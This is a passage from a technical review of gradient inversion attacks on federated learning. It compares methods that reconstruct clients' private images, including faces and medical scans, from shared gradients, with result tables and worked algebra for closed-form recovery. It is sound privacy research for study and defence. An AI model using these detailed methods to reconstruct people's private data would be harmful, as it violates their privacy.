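| GradInversion, exact statistics | ResNet-50, features learned without labels | 12.93 dB | 0.484 |
| GradInversion, exact statistics | ResNet-50, standard training | 11.77 dB | 0.584 |
| GradInversion, exact statistics | ResNet-18, standard training | 10.73 dB | 0.693 |
| GradInversion, running averages | ResNet-50 | 11.24 dB | 0.633 |
| Geiping and colleagues' attack | ResNet-50 | 11.70 dB | 0.749 |

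With running averages, GradInversion had a lower PSNR than the older attack, though its LPIPS was still better.

### Why squared distance beat cosine similarity

Yin and colleagues went back to comparing gradients by distance, because it worked better than cosine similarity in their tests. This seems to contradict Geiping and colleagues, but the two groups measured different things. Geiping and colleagues compared the reconstructed images with the originals. Yin and colleagues compared the final gradients with the client's:

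| The search minimised | Final distance | Final cosine distance | Entries with the correct sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance | 5.965 | 0.139 | 79.0% |
| Distance | 3.835 | 0.110 | 80.9% |

Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity. The search that minimised plain distance ended with a lower cosine distance than the search that minimised cosine distance directly, so the second search did not find the best solution to its own problem. The experiment therefore shows that plain distance was easier to minimise on this network, but not that minimising it leads to better images.

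The formulas also treat layers differently. Geiping and colleagues' ablation used one squared distance over all the weights, which layers with large gradients can dominate. Yin and colleagues' formula adds up each layer's unsquared distance, which gives layers with small gradients more influence. This difference may explain part of the disagreement, but neither group tested it. Later attacks reached 224 by 224 pixels with both measures, so the choice between them can't determine whether an attack succeeds at this size.

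### Attacks without batch statistics or labels

In *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, Huang, Gupta and colleagues found that the published code of Geiping and colleagues gives the attacker the exact batch normalisation statistics of the private images. Federated learning doesn't require clients to send these statistics. Having them gives the attacker an advantage when the network is in training mode, but not when it has no batch normalisation or uses fixed statistics, which the server knows anyway.

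Huang and colleagues took away the exact statistics and tried two alternatives. The first normalised the dummy images with the model's running averages, which gave poor results on both small and large images. The second normalised them with their own statistics and penalised deviations from the running averages, as Yin and colleagues had suggested.

On batches of 16 CIFAR-10 images, the second substitute worked fairly well, though the average LPIPS rose from 0.41 to 0.49 and some details were lost. On a single ImageNet photograph, it failed to produce a recognisable picture, even though Huang and colleagues ran the attack five times on each photograph and showed the best result. They conclude that the attack works only on low-resolution images when the attacker lacks this information. That conclusion applies to the 2020 attack with these two substitutes, and leaves open whether an attacker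 could work out the statistics from the gradient itself.

Knowing the labels also helps the attack. Any batch of 16 CIFAR-10 images must contain repeated classes, and the sign rules can't be used to determine how many images share a class. Huang and colleagues got worse reconstructions when the attack had to search for the labels of such a batch along with the images.

They could not test GradInversion because its code was not available. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues later ran a version of it without batch statistics on photographs of faces, and it did worse than Geiping and colleagues' attack.

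### Vision transformers

Vision transformers have no batch normalisation, so a client has no batch statistics to send or withhold. *GradViT* (Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues, 2022) instead uses statistics from a separate ResNet-50. The attack passes the dummy images through this network and penalises them if their statistics differ from its running averages. The ResNet-50 was not trained on the private images, so it serves only as a prior on what photographs look like.

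As with LoRA fine-tuning, the search often recovers the right patches in the wrong order. GradViT penalises abrupt colour changes where two patches meet, which pushes the search towards an arrangement in which the patches fit together.

The timing of the penalties also mattered. Hatamizadeh and colleagues ran Adam for 120,000 steps. They left out the ResNet-50 prior for the first half, then added it and halved the weight of the gradient distance for the second half. Using the prior from the start slightly lowered the PSNR, from 11.43 to 11.29 decibels. Delaying the prior raised the PSNR to 13.40, and adding the penalty on patch borders raised it to 15.52.

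The results for batches of eight ImageNet photographs were:

| Attack | Network | PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradInversion | ResNet-50 | 12.93 dB | 0.484 |
| GradInversion | ViT-B/16 | 10.82 dB | 0.708 |
| GradViT | ResNet-50 | 11.64 dB | 0.454 |
| GradViT | ViT-B/16 | 15.52 dB | 0.295 |

Hatamizadeh and colleagues conclude that transformers leak more than convolutional networks. The table supports this for their own attack, which they designed for transformers, but GradInversion gives the opposite ranking. Transformers that cut the image into smaller patches leaked more. For the same size of model, the PSNR was 15.52 with patches of 16 by 16 pixels and 13.60 with patches of 32 by 32.

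The attack still revealed the main features of the photographs in batches of 30, the most that fitted into memory. On faces of 112 by 112 pixels, Hatamizadeh and colleagues looked for the right person among 15,000. They identified all four people in one batch and six of the eight in another. They ran this test only once for each batch size, so these rates are based on very few faces.

### Labels first, then one layer after another

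In *High-Fidelity Gradient Inversion in Distributed Learning*, Ye, Luo and colleagues (2024) presented a two-stage attack that dealt with repeated labels and with searches that get stuck.

The first stage counts how many images belong to each class. Early in training, the last layer's gradient for a class is roughly proportional to the sum of the features of that class's images, so two images should give a gradient about twice as large as one. But different images activate different features. Ye and colleagues solve this by sorting each image's features by size, because the values at some ranks are nearly the same for every image.

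1. Collect some public images (they used 40 from the web), compute their features and sort them.
2. Find the 20 ranks at which the values vary least.
3. Guess how many images each class has, and predict the sorted gradient at those ranks.
4. Combine and alter the guesses, for example by moving one image from one class to another, and keep those that fit the client's gradient best.

This takes less than a second, but the attacker must know the batch size. In one example with two images from each of two classes, GradInversion's rule found both classes but added two wrong ones, and its reconstructions had an LPIPS of 0.74. Ye and colleagues' attack found the correct number of images in each class, and its reconstructions had an LPIPS of 0.27.

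The second stage reconstructs the images with Adam and cosine similarity over 15,000 steps. At first, the attack matches only the gradients of the deepest layers. It then adds shallower layers one group at a time, so the solution to each easier problem is the starting point for a harder one. The total variation penalty begins after 3,000 steps, and the batch normalisation penalty, which uses stored statistics, begins after 5,000. The attack also leaves a random 30% of the gradient entries out of the matching. Ye and colleagues found that this keeps objects from shifting, without the parallel runs that GradInversion needs.

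They compared four attacks on a trained ResNet-34, using batches of eight ImageNet photographs with different labels:

| Attack | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting noise | 9.82 dB | 0.21 | 1.39 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 9.31 dB | 0.25 | 1.01 |
| Geiping and colleagues | 11.99 dB | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| GradInversion | 13.22 dB | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Ye and colleagues | 15.12 dB | 0.49 | 0.33 |

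The order in which the attack used the gradients made the greatest difference. In a separate ablation, matching them in steps raised the PSNR from 10.79 to 14.71 decibels and lowered the LPIPS from 0.57 to 0.27. Delaying the priors then brought a smaller gain, raising the PSNR to 15.99 decibels and lowering the LPIPS to 0.23. The stepwise version receives the same gradient from the client, so its gain must come from a better search.

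Ye and colleagues also tested which layers the attacker needs. A ResNet-34 has four blocks of layers, and the fourth is the deepest:

| Gradients used | LPIPS |
|---|---|
| Block 4 | 0.36 |
| Blocks 3 and 4 | 0.31 |
| Blocks 2, 3 and 4 | 0.27 |
| All blocks | 0.42 |

Adding the first block's gradients made the reconstructed images worse, although it gave the attacker more equations. Ye and colleagues explain that shallow gradients depend on exact pixel values, whereas their attack tolerates small colour errors, so forcing these gradients to match produces unnatural patches. They left the first block out of their other experiments.

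This result also shows how much such attacks depend on priors. As in ResNet-18, the gradients of the deepest layers can't determine every pixel, but the attack still used them to reconstruct a recognisable picture. Assumptions about smoothness and typical image statistics must have supplied some of the missing information.

Badiya and colleagues suggest that matching gradients layer by layer could overlook how the gradients of different layers depend on one another.

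### A face attack from 2025

*Deep Face Leakage* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) uses "high-quality" to describe the facial detail in its reconstructions, not their resolution. The attack reconstructed faces at 56 by 56 and 112 by 112 pixels, mostly one at a time, and the larger faces were harder to recover.

The DFLeak attack starts its search from a real face instead of noise. The attacker can divide the last layer's weight gradients by its bias gradients to calculate the features that enter that layer, and then choose the face with the most similar features from a set of 100 public faces. The search continues from that face with the objective of Geiping and colleagues until the matching loss falls below 0.3.

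At that point, the attacker uses a face restoration model, a network that turns blurred faces into sharp ones. Applied directly, it produced a sharp face of a different person. Zhang and colleagues therefore average three restorations and copy only the pixels that differ least from the current reconstruction. They repeat this step, which they call residual optimisation, four times, copying a larger share of the pixels as the attack progresses. They also slow down later changes to the copied pixels so that the smoothness penalty doesn't blur them again.

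The attack beat four older ones on both sets of faces. Choosing the starting face improved the SSIM only slightly, by nearly 2% over starting from a random face, which was about 2% better than starting from a plain green image. The main benefit of choosing the face was that fewer searches failed completely.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to reconstruct 224 by 224 pixel photographs from ImageNet. They started from noise, replaced the face model with an image generator trained on ImageNet, and attacked a ResNet-18 that distinguished only 25 classes. Their attack outperformed Geiping and colleagues' on most measures, but the images were the same size as in 2020.

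### Which change raised the limit

No one seems to have tested changes to the 2019 attack one at a time on single photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. The closest evidence is Yin and colleagues' comparison on batches of eight, where the 2019 attack scored an LPIPS of 1.319, hardly better than noise. Gradient matching with Adam and labels found in advance scored 0.919, and adding the priors and the agreement between runs lowered this to 0.484, so the better search and the extra information both seem to have helped. In the table, "stored statistics" are running averages, and "exact statistics" come from the private batch.

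| Attack | Image size | Network | Batch size | Optimiser | Extra information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues (2019) | Up to 64 × 64 | ResNet-56 with sigmoid | Up to 8 | L-BFGS | None |
| Geiping and colleagues (2020) | 224 × 224 | ResNet-18, ResNet-152 | 1 | Adam with signed slopes | Label, smoothness, exact statistics |
| Yin and colleagues (2021) | 224 × 224 | ResNet-50 | 8 to 48 | Adam | Exact statistics, smoothness, agreement between runs |
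| Hatamizadeh and colleagues (2022) | 224 × 224 | ViT-B/16 | 8 to 30 | Adam | Stored statistics of a separate ResNet-50, smooth patch borders, agreement between runs |
| Ye and colleagues (2024) | 224 × 224 | ResNet-34 | 8 to 64 | Adam | Stored statistics, smoothness, 40 public images |
| Zhang and colleagues (2025), faces | 112 × 112 | ResNet-18 | 1 to 8 | Adam | 100 public faces, smoothness, face restoration model |
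| Zhang and colleagues (2025), ImageNet | 224 × 224 | ResNet-18 with 25 classes | 1 | Adam | Smoothness, image generator |

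## Do attacks that use generative models recover the image or invent a plausible one?

Attacks that use generative models can recover the private image or invent a plausible one, and the usual scores often don't show which has happened. If an attacker searches only the images that a trained generator can produce, the result is usually a convincing picture of a similar subject rather than the private image. Attackers who also adjust the generator, or refine its output by ordinary gradient matching, have recovered small images almost exactly. There is less evidence of real recovery at 224 by 224 pixels and above, particularly for fine detail.

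### Searching a latent vector instead of pixels

An image generator is a network that turns a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, into an image. Many attacks use a GAN (generative adversarial network), whose generator is trained to make images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. After training, the generator turns almost any latent vector into a realistic image.

An attacker with such a generator, written Gen, searches for the latent vector *z* that minimises

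D(Gen(z)) + λR(z)

*D* is the same matching distance as before, computed for the generated image. *R* penalises latent vectors unlike those used to train the generator, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Total variation and batch statistics only favour some images over others, whereas a fixed generator excludes every image it can't produce.

*Auditing Privacy Defenses in Federated Learning via Generative Gradient Leakage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack, GGL, that searches for the 128-number latent vector of a generator called BigGAN. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so GGL has 1,176 times fewer unknowns than a pixel search. With the 1,728 weight gradients of the first layer counted earlier, GGL has 13.5 gradient entries per unknown, while a pixel search has 87 unknowns per entry. A larger image adds no unknowns as long as the latent vector stays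 the same length.

Some generators are less compact. *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) gives 8,192 latent numbers for StyleGAN, which is still only 1/24 of the number of pixel values in a 256 by 256 color image.

Fewer unknowns help only if the generator can produce something close to the private image. Jeon and colleagues prove that the error of the best latent match shrinks to zero as the generator's error does. But the proof assumes that the activation functions are smooth, which excludes ReLU, and that only one image has the private gradient. It therefore doesn't cover the case where several images share that gradient and the attack can return a plausible image that isn't the private one.

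An attack that uses a generative model can match the gradient exactly and still invent detail. Suppose the private image has two pixels, (0.9, 0.1), and the gradient determines only that they add up to 1. If the generator can only make images whose two pixels are equal, the attacker gets (0.5, 0.5). This image matches the gradient and looks normal, but the even split comes from the generator. *HalluGen* (2025), a paper on image restoration, calls such errors extrinsic hallucinations: wrong detail that doesn't affect the measurement and so still agrees with it.

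### Why the search is still hard

Li and colleagues compared Adam with two optimisers that use the objective's value but not its slope. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the values found so far and uses it to choose the next point to try. CMA-ES, an evolution strategy, samples latent vectors from a random distribution, then shifts and reshapes that distribution towards the best ones. It tracks how every pair of unknowns varies together, which takes a matrix of 16,384 entries for 128 unknowns but about 23 billion for 150,528 pixel values, so the method is practical only because the latent vector is short.

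They attacked single images on an untrained ResNet-18, using faces of 32 by 32 pixels and ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224:

| Optimiser | Faces, PSNR | Faces, LPIPS | ImageNet, PSNR | ImageNet, LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 13.70 dB | 0.144 | 2.44 dB | 0.798 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 10.95 dB | 0.216 | 5.78 dB | 0.617 |
| CMA-ES | 11.50 dB | 0.214 | 5.74 dB | 0.574 |

Li and colleagues describe the three optimizers as similar on faces, although Adam scored more than 2 decibels higher. On ImageNet, Adam recovered nothing useful beyond the class, and its results depended heavily on the starting point. The other two produced images that resembled the originals in content but did not match them pixel by pixel. For comparison, a plain mid-grey image would score at least 6 decibels if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

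Li and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. The faces are all aligned in the same way while ImageNet is varied, and BigGAN is a deeper network than the face generator. The chain rule shows why depth matters:

∂D/∂z = (∂Gen/∂z)ᵀ · ∂D/∂x′

The slopes for the pixels, which already had the problems described earlier, now also pass backwards through the generator. They almost vanish where changing *z* hardly changes the generator's output, and where the output is very sensitive to *z*, a small step produces a quite different picture. The attacker also can't move the pixels straight towards the private image, because the search has to pass through images that the generator can make, and these may match the gradient worse before they match it better. A short latent vector therefore eases the shortage of equations but can make the objective harder to optimize.

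Li and colleagues plotted the objective and found several local minima. They also used the original image to search for the best latent vector. The resulting picture was more similar to the original than their attack's, but had a larger gradient distance, so even a perfect optimiser would not have returned it. This can happen when the generator can't produce the private image exactly. No latent vector then reaches a gradient distance of zero, and the image with the closest gradient may not be the most similar one.

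### Letting the generator change

Jeon and colleagues found that the latent search soon stops improving because the generator is imperfect. Their attack, GIAS, therefore then adjusts the generator's weights separately for each private image. On batches of four ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, searching pixels gave a PSNR of 13.78 decibels, searching only the latent vector gave 14.27, and GIAS gave 15.58. When they attacked faces with a generator trained on CIFAR-10, the latent search failed completely.

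In *GIFD*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2023) adjusted the values inside the generator, not its weights, one layer at a time from the latent vector towards the output. A limit on how far these values can move keeps the images realistic. Searching too many layers lowered the gradient distance further but made the images less like the originals, so they chose the layer to stop at by testing on other images whose originals they had.

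They also compared the attacks on damaged gradients. These are PSNR values for single ImageNet photographs at 64 by 64 pixels:

| Attack | What it searches | Intact gradient | Noise added | 90% of entries deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geiping and colleagues | Pixels | 17.08 dB | 11.07 dB | 12.08 dB |
| GGL | Latent vector | 13.39 dB | 12.76 dB | 12.68 dB |
| GIAS | Latent vector, then weights | 17.49 dB | 12.54 dB | 15.17 dB |
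| GIFD | Latent vector, then inner layers | 20.05 dB | 13.26 dB | 16.02 dB |

GGL's score hardly depends on whether the gradient is intact or on the batch size. It was 12.75 decibels for one image and 12.60 for eight, while the pixel search's score fell from 17.46 to 13.66. This may be because GGL has only 128 unknowns to find, which takes very little information. Or most of the score may come from the class label, which the attacker reads from the gradient and gives to BigGAN, and from what BigGAN has learned about how that class looks. The low score on an intact gradient favours the second explanation. Scoring images that BigGAN makes from the right label and a random latent vector would help to decide between them.

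GGL had the best score on faces when the gradient was noisy. Fang and colleagues explain that it still produces well-formed faces, which score fairly well despite being quite different from the originals. Guo and colleagues likewise conclude that searching a fixed generator recovers only images similar in meaning to the original.

### A generator that has seen no images

*Generative Gradient Inversion via Over-Parameterized Networks in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses an untrained generator called CI-Net. (These researchers are not the group behind the DFLeak face attack.) The attacker keeps a random latent vector fixed and adjusts only the generator's weights until the gradient of the generated images matches the observed one.

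Zhang and colleagues recommend giving the generator more weights than the network under attack. This increases the number of unknowns the attacker must solve for, whereas the original idea was to reduce it. In their test on a small network, generators with 8 or 16 feature channels did poorly, while one with 128 reconstructed the images almost perfectly.

CI-Net uses no training images, but its structure still acts as a prior. Convolution and repeated enlargement make neighbouring pixels alike, so the generator fits natural images more easily than noise. CI-Net recovered four private CIFAR-10 photographs but failed when the four private images were random noise.

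On batches of 128 CIFAR-10 images, CI-Net reached 31.40 decibels, and GIAS, the next best attack, reached 11.05. On batches of 24 ImageNet photographs at 256 by 256 pixels, CI-Net reached 19.64 decibels and an SSIM of 0.52, against 8.03 and 0.04 for GIAS. CI-Net's ImageNet reconstructions were blurred but recognisable. Since its generator was never trained on photographs, the recognisable content must come from the gradient.

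The attacked network was a ResNet-18 with sigmoid in place of ReLU, a substitution Zhu and colleagues also made in 2019. Guo and colleagues found that CI-Net fails with other activation functions, so these results provide little evidence about ordinary networks.

### Training a network to read gradients

An attacker can also avoid the search by collecting many images with their gradients and training a network to predict an image from its gradient. *Gradient Inversion Transcript* (Chen and Liu, 2025) builds such a network, called GIT, from small networks arranged in the order of backpropagation. Each small network estimates the input to one layer of the attacked model from that layer's output and the nearby gradients, and the last one produces the image.

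GIT needs neither the model's weights nor the labels. But the attacker has to know the architecture and feed images to one client to see the resulting gradients, which is more than an honest-but-curious server does. Chen and Liu used 10,000 such pairs. They compared GIT with LTI, an earlier network of this kind with a fixed design, and with the attack of Geiping and colleagues. They also used GIT's output as the starting image for that attack. They don't give the pixel size of their ImageNet photographs. The PSNR values were:

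| Data and network | Geiping and colleagues | LTI | GIT | GIT, then Geiping and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 11.27 dB | 19.17 dB | 20.38 dB | 31.25 dB |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 10.75 dB | 15.32 dB | 15.53 dB | 31.34 dB |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 9.17 dB | 14.25 dB | 14.42 dB | 16.78 dB |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 7.64 dB | 13.37 dB | 15.25 dB | 17.21 dB |

The values in the first column seem too low. Geiping and colleagues reported almost 20 decibels on an untrained ResNet with CIFAR-10, and Guo and colleagues got 22 with the same attack, so GIT's lead is probably smaller than it looks. GIT is clearly faster, though. After 13,011 seconds of training for ImageNet on a ResNet, it needed less than a thousandth of a second per image, while the search took over an hour.

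GIT tends to produce a blurred image rather than invent a plausible one, because it learns to minimise the mean squared error. When several images fit a gradient, their average has the lowest expected error. Chen and Liu found that GIT reconstructed images with large areas of one colour best and complex scenes worst. On ImageNet with a ResNet, the LPIPS was 0.85, which is very poor.

The last column is the best evidence of recovery in these experiments. On CIFAR-10, a score of 31 decibels implies a pixel error too small for a generator to achieve just by producing a plausible frog, so the gradient must have supplied the detail. The ImageNet scores are too low to support the same argument.

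### Guiding a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. It generates a new one by starting from pure noise and cleaning it in many small steps, and an attacker can steer these steps with the client's gradient. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GradInvDiff*, did this for medical images, with diffusion models trained on public images of the same type. Each step of their attack works as follows:

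1. The diffusion model predicts a slightly cleaner image, μ.
2. Starting from μ, Adam takes five steps to bring the image's gradient closer to the client's. The result is μ*.
3. The attack mixes the two images as γμ* + (1 − γ)μ.
4. It adds random noise, but only along the line between μ and μ*.

The weight γ falls steadily from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. The client's gradient therefore most influences the outlines, which form early, and the diffusion model most influences the fine detail, which forms last.

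Wang and colleagues compared their attack with that of Geiping and colleagues and with GGDM, an earlier diffusion attack that applies the gradient's guidance at a constant strength. Each cell gives PSNR in decibels, SSIM and LPIPS:

| Images | Size | Network | Geiping and colleagues | GGDM | GradInvDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 64 × 64 | ResNet-18 | 11.5 / 0.449 / 0.315 | 14.4 / 0.539 / 0.238 | 17.8 / 0.578 / 0.185 |
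| Liver CT slices | 64 × 64 | ResNet-18 | 14.2 / 0.382 / 0.655 | 15.1 / 0.426 / 0.599 | 20.7 / 0.711 / 0.298 |
| Chest X-rays | 224 × 224 | ResNet-18 | 15.7 / 0.264 / 0.797 | 16.8 / 0.487 / 0.589 | 16.4 / 0.471 / 0.249 |
| Chest X-rays | 224 × 224 | LeNet | 20.2 / 0.784 / 0.583 | 20.1 / 0.791 / 0.445 | 21.3 / 0.716 / 0.164 |

On the 64 by 64 images, GradInvDiff improved every score with a ResNet-18. With a LeNet, its SSIM on the blood cells was slightly below GGDM's (0.633 against 0.648). On the large X-rays with a ResNet-18, its LPIPS was less than half GGDM's, but its PSNR and SSIM were slightly lower. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a known trade-off between realistic and accurate images. The same pattern would also appear if the diffusion model added convincing texture in the wrong places.

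They write that the attack recovers details critical for diagnosis, but they measured only these three scores. Chest X-rays look much alike, so a reconstruction could score well even if it showed healthy tissue where the patient has a tumour. A radiologist could test the claim by comparing diagnoses made from the originals with those made from the reconstructions.

*Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses diffusion models to attack clients that add noise to their gradients. It reports better reconstructions than earlier attacks, without knowing what kind of data the client holds. Because noise removes information, the diffusion model has more to fill in, so good-looking results need more checking than they would if the gradients had no added noise.

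### How to tell recovery from invention

The most direct test would be to add a mark to the private image that the generator is unlikely to produce on its own, such as a scar or a handwritten number, and run the attack on the image with and without it. If the mark appears only in the reconstruction of the marked image, the information about it came from the gradient. Repeating the attack with a different generator would also help, because details that change with the generator probably came from it. No published test of these attacks seems to have used planted marks.

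*Spotting Hallucinations in Inverse Problems with Data-Driven Priors* (2023) describes a method from astronomy for identifying which pixels of a reconstructed image were invented. In one test, half of a galaxy image was blank, and a generative model serving as the prior filled it in. The method scored each pixel by how tightly the data and the prior each constrained it, and attributed most of the blank half to the prior. The same comparison should be possible when the data is a gradient, though it would take a lot of computation for a large network.

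Some attack papers come close to testing whether an attack recovers the image or invents one, by using images unlike the generator's training data. Fang and colleagues attacked 64-by-64-pixel cartoons of guitars, elephants and horses with a generator trained on ImageNet. Their method, GIFD, reached 22.8 decibels, 3.8 more than GIAS, so it recovered a style largely foreign to its generator. On art paintings, GGL and GIAS did worse than attacks without a generator, which suggests that the wrong prior can make reconstructions worse.

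Chen and Liu trained GIT on one collection of faces and attacked images from another, which lowered the PSNR from 17.93 to 15.54 decibels. They also trained it on eight classes of CIFAR-10 and attacked images from eight classes, but six of those were also in the training set.

Li and colleagues looked at GGL's failures on unusual photographs when a defence had altered the gradient. In one reconstruction, the object faced a different way than in the original. In another, a person next to a Bernese mountain dog had disappeared, presumably because few ImageNet pictures of that breed include people. Someone who saw only that reconstruction would have had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

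### When a likeness is enough

An attacker may not need the exact pixels. When clients used defences, GGL didn't recover the right face, but according to Li and colleagues it did reveal gender, hair style, hair colour, skin colour and head position. Any of these could help identify someone or expose something private.

The attributes of a generated face count as a leak only if they come from the gradient and are right more often than guesses would be. Gender is a poor example because the attacked network was a gender classifier. Its label was gender, which an attacker can read from the last layer's gradient without generating a face.

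*Exploring User-level Gradient Inversion with a Diffusion Prior* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a later paper with the same lead author, measured attributes directly. Its attack targeted batches of 30 photographs of one person, on a network that classified attractiveness. The attack produces a single representative face instead of recovering every photograph. Software then judged the face's gender, race, age and likeness to the real person.

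The diffusion attack always produced a detectable face. Only 3% of the images from Geiping and colleagues' attack and 17% of those from GIAS contained one. Yet apart from gender, the realistic faces gave no advantage on most attributes. The distorted images from the older attacks may have held as many useful clues. (The comparison favours GIAS somewhat, since its generator had seen the private photographs in training.)

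Li and colleagues also noticed that most failed runs went wrong near the end, when the diffusion model adds detail, and they suspect that the model is hallucinating. Skipping those last stages might make the inferred attributes more accurate, but the face would look less realistic.

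## Can an image be computed from the gradient without any search?

An image can be computed from the gradient without any search if it goes straight into a fully connected layer. The attacker divides one part of the gradient by another and gets the exact pixel values, whatever the image's size. Most image networks begin with convolutional layers, however, where the same division gives only a blend of small patches. Closed-form attacks, which use algebra instead of a search, can work backwards through small convolutional networks. They have recovered 64 by 64 pixel photographs almost perfectly and 112 by 112 pixel photographs less well.

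### Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient

A neuron in a fully connected layer multiplies each input value by its own weight, adds up the products and then adds a constant called the bias:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Let δ be the neuron's error signal, the rate at which the loss rises when *z* rises. Raising the weight w₁ slightly raises *z* by x₁ times as much, while raising the bias raises *z* by the same amount. By the chain rule, the gradient entries are therefore

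∂ℓ/∂w₁ = δ · x₁ and ∂ℓ/∂b = δ

The client sends both the weight gradient, δx₁, and the bias gradient, δ. Dividing the first by the second gives x₁, and the same method recovers every other input value. Zhu and Blaschko credit this result to a 2018 paper by Phong and colleagues.

Suppose the private input is (0.2, 0.7, 0.5) and a neuron's error signal is 0.4. The client sends a weight gradient of (0.08, 0.28, 0.20) and a bias gradient of 0.4. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives back (0.2, 0.7, 0.5). The attacker doesn't need to know the label, the weights or the rest of the network. A second neuron with an error signal of −3 would send (−0.6, −2.1, −1.5) and −3, which give the same result. If the client has added noise to its gradient, the attacker can average the copies of the input recovered from many neurons.

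The division fails for a neuron whose ReLU is off, because all its gradient entries are zero. It also needs a bias, and Zhu and Blaschko note that removing the bias disables the attack. Even then, the weight gradient is the image multiplied by a single unknown number, so an attacker who displays it as a picture sees the image with the wrong brightness or as a negative.

Image size doesn't matter here because every pixel value has its own weight in every neuron. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a single active neuron supplies 150,528 weight gradients, one for each value. Extra input channels don't matter either, since their values also have their own weights. But such layers need a lot of memory. A layer with 1,000 neurons would have about 150 million weights, roughly 13 times as many as a whole ResNet-18.

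### Why a batch mixes the images

When the client averages over a batch, each neuron's gradient combines the contributions of all the images that activate it. Suppose a second image, (0.8, 0.1, 0.3), reaches the same neuron with an error signal of −0.2. Its contribution to the weight gradient is (−0.16, −0.02, −0.06), which brings the total to (−0.08, 0.26, 0.14) for the weights and 0.2 for the bias. Averaging would halve all four numbers and leave their ratios unchanged. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient now gives the attacker (−0.4, 1.3, 0.7).

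The computed image is twice the first image minus the second. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* shows that the result is always a mixture whose shares add up to 1, here 2 and −1. Because the shares can be negative, the mixture may contain impossible pixel values such as −0.4, from which the attacker can tell that it isn't a real image.

If the second image had not activated the neuron, it would have contributed nothing to its gradient, and the division would have returned the first image exactly. Many closed-form attacks on batches therefore depend on finding or creating neurons that only one image activates.

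### Why convolutional layers are harder

A convolutional layer's gradient is the sum of contributions from every position, so even a single image behaves like a batch of small patches, each with its own error signal.

When a filter that covers two values at a time is applied to the earlier input (0.2, 0.7, 0.5), it covers the patches (0.2, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.5). If their error signals are 1 and 2, the weight gradient is (1.6, 1.7) and the bias gradient is 3. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives about (0.53, 0.57), a weighted average of the two patches.

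An attacker who knew the two error signals separately could do better. The first filter would give two equations:

x₁ + 2x₂ = 1.6 and x₂ + 2x₃ = 1.7

That isn't enough for three unknowns, but a second filter gives two more. If its error signals are 1 and −1, its weight gradient is (−0.5, 0.2), so

x₁ − x₂ = −0.5 and x₂ − x₃ = 0.2

The only solution to all four equations is (0.2, 0.7, 0.5). A closed-form attack on a convolutional layer therefore has to find the error signals at every position. The bias gradient gives only the sum of these signals, so the attacker has to work out each one from the later layers.

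### R-GAP works backwards from the last layer

Zhu and Blaschko's attack, R-GAP, recovers the input of each layer in turn, from the output of the network back to the image. They describe it for one image and a network that distinguishes two classes:

1. Multiply each weight in the last layer by its gradient and add up the products. This sum depends only on the network's output for the correct class, so the attacker can calculate that output from it.
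2. Use the output to compute the last layer's error signal, and solve for the values that entered the layer.
3. Undo the activation function to find what the previous layer computed, and pass the error signal back to that layer.
4. Solve two sets of equations for that layer's input: those from its weight gradients, as in the example above, and those from its outputs.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the first layer, whose input is the image.

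Step 1 sometimes leaves two possible outputs, one for the private image and one for the faint "twin" with the same gradient.

R-GAP cannot get stuck in a local minimum, but its errors carry over from layer to layer. It uses each layer's solution in the equations for the layer before it, so a mistake near the output affects every layer solved afterwards. If the attacker in the example had taken the error signals to be 1 and 2.1 instead of 1 and 2, the best fit to the four equations would have been about (0.18, 0.68, 0.48). In a real network, those wrong values would then distort the next set of equations.

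How fast the errors grow depends on each layer's condition number. On the LeNet with sigmoid activations, the condition numbers were 32 in the third convolutional layer, 6,100 in the second and 18,000 in the first. R-GAP solves the layers in that order, so it amplifies errors most in the last step, where it computes the image. This helps to explain why gradient matching, which fits all the layers at once, was more accurate on that network.

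Zhu and Blaschko also combined R-GAP with gradient matching. Real images are smoother than failed reconstructions, so an attacker can run both attacks and keep the smoother result. On CIFAR-10 photographs, this lowered the mean squared error from 0.010 with R-GAP alone to 0.0069. Starting gradient matching from R-GAP's result was less reliable. On the sigmoid LeNet it gave an almost perfect image in 8% of the usual iterations, but with leaky ReLU it made R-GAP's nearly exact image worse.

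R-GAP handles only one image at a time. Zhu and Blaschko left batches as an open problem.

### R-CONV and larger images

*Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* presents R-CONV++, an extension of a 2024 attack called R-CONV. The attacker is an honest-but-curious server, and the target is a network of convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones. The attack begins at the first fully connected layer, where the simple division gives the exact output of the convolutional layers. Multiplying that layer's bias gradients by its weights gives the error signals for this output.

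The attacker needs only the derivative of an activation function to pass these error signals back through it. ReLU's derivative is 1 if the output is positive and 0 otherwise, so the attacker can read it from the output. R-GAP, however, has to invert the activation function, which is impossible wherever ReLU outputs zero.

With the error signals known, the attacker can solve the weight-gradient equations for one input channel at a time. Each filter has its own small grid of weights for each channel, so a colour image needs no more filters than a greyscale one. More pixels do require more filters. The paper puts the minimum at the number of pixels in a channel divided by the number of weights in one grid. For filters of 5 by 5, that works out as follows:

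| Image size | Filters needed |
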